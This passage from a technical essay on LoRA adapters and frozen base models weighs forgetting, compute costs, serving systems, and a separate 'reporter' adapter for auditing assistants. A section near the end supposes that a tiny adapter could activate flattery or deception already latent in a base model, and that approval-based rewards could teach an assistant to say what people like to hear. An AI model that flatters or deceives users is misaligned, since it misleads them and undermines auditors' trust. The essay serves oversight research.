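Forgetting is less serious with a frozen base model, because developers can recover all of its original abilities by switching the adapter off. But those abilities remain impaired in an assistant whose adapter is always on. Full fine-tuning sometimes causes more forgetting than an adapter does. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) trained a model to plan how to look up answers about images. Full fine-tuning and LoRA produced similarly good planners, but only the LoRA version could still answer ordinary questions about images.

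Developers who want an assistant to know recent events could continue training the base model on text prediction before freezing it. The adapter would then need less capacity, and a reporter could look for the new facts in the base model. An adapter can also store the facts, but less reliably. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that high-rank adapters on a one-billion-parameter model matched or slightly beat full training on questions about the news. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) concluded that adapters are rarely enough as the only store of knowledge, but can usefully supplement documents in the prompt.

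### Heads and selected weights

A head trained on a frozen base model's states leaves the model's capabilities intact but can't add new ones. It is therefore suitable for a reporter but nearly useless for turning a base model into an assistant.

Training some of the original weights in full is a more realistic alternative. Sawada and Goyal tried this on the MLP down-projection matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the training mixture from their rank tests. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

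| Training | Training mixture | Wikipedia text | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected matrices in full | 5.64 | 16.6 | 3.6 |
| LoRA on the same matrices, rank 896 | 4.77 | 19.6 | 5.8 |
| TinyLoRA and two other very small adapters | 9.7 to 11.5 | 13.0 to 13.2 | 3.8 to 3.9 |

Full training of the selected matrices learned the mixture less well than LoRA and did less damage elsewhere, though this was a single run. LoRA at rank 896, the highest possible for these matrices, could represent every change that full training could, so the difference must come from how the two methods train. The very small adapters did the least damage on Wikipedia text, and nearly as little damage on computer code as full training of the selected matrices, mainly because they had learned so little of the mixture.

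Training only the last few layers would suit the proposal best, but it seems largely untested as a way to build a whole assistant. The closest evidence is that adapters on a subset of layers can do almost as well as adapters on all of them, though those experiments started from already capable models and taught them particular tasks.

### Systems that keep one model frozen

Companies already train and run very large models this way. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The servers that generate the model's answers load the released weights once and never change them. After each training step they receive only a new adapter, and they add its output to that of the frozen weights. In 12 hours, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, rose from 43.3% to 76.7%.

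Several adapters can also share one frozen model. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a system that runs a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines and chooses an adapter separately for each token. With four requests at a time, using four different adapters instead of one reduced output speed by only 0.9%. Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* describes a similar service for Kimi K3, which is in private preview.

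Training through an adapter also saves computation. For a square matrix of width N, each token takes about N² multiplications to run the model forward, N² to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how the matrix itself should change. LoRA replaces the last of these with much smaller calculations for A and B, so the ratio to full fine-tuning is

(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N²

With a width of 4,096 and rank 16, this is 67%.

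Full fine-tuning is still used even at this scale. Miles, the training software that LMSYS describes, supports both methods for Inkling, and Applied Compute's *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* describes full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 on a long coding task, even though this strains the company's systems. None of these companies published a comparison of an adapter and full fine-tuning on the same task, so their systems show that the frozen design is practical, but not that it preserves full capability.

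### Why a cheap adapter is weak evidence of simple behaviour

If a tiny adapter can make a model good at mathematics, then confining post-training to one loses little capability. But the same result weakens the case for measuring the adapter's size. The 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues trained amount to 208 bits, less than half of the 500 bits assumed earlier for a human simulator that uses the base model's representation of people. No practical size limit would allow the useful change and reliably exclude the harmful one.

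This problem gets worse as models grow. Morris and colleagues expect that developers will be able to train trillion-parameter models for many tasks by adjusting only a handful of parameters. A larger base model contains more skills and characters that a short instruction could select, so developers can infer less from an adapter's size about what the assistant will do.

A small adapter can't contain a large body of new facts, and the customer-service experiments suggest that it may struggle to add a complicated procedure the base model lacks. If an assistant with a tiny adapter shows sophisticated behavior, most of that sophistication must come from the base model. An auditor therefore knows to look there, but base models have learned from a great deal of writing by and about people who flatter and deceive, so they may already be able to do both.

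The change made by full fine-tuning can also have a short description. Anyone with the base model, the training program, the problems and the random seeds could in principle rebuild a fully fine-tuned model from the 320,000 scores in its reinforcement learning run. So an adapter's main advantage is that it keeps the change in a separate file that developers can penalize, inspect and remove, not that it makes the change small.

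Developers could take advantage of the difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning by using a large, lightly penalised adapter for the first and a much smaller one for the second. An assistant could easily learn to say what people like to hear from rewards based on human approval, and the smaller adapter would keep the effects of those rewards separate. But if the base model already contains that behaviour, even a very small adapter could switch it on.

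### The cost of a dedicated reporter

A dedicated reporter avoids nearly all of these losses because its adapter is off while the assistant works. Developers can train the assistant however they like, including by full fine-tuning on long procedures, and freeze it once training is done. If a strong penalty makes the adapter worse, it degrades only the reports.

The reporter needs only modest extra resources to run. Its adapter takes up little memory, and it can share one set of frozen weights with the assistant on the same server, as the adapters for Inkling do. This works even if the assistant is also an adapter on a base model. The sum of two low-rank updates is another low-rank update, so developers can store the assistant's and reporter's adapters together as a single adapter, whose rank is the sum of theirs, and switch to it when someone asks a question. The extra computation for each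 report is probably a larger burden than the memory, especially if the reporter has to reread a long conversation with its adapter on.
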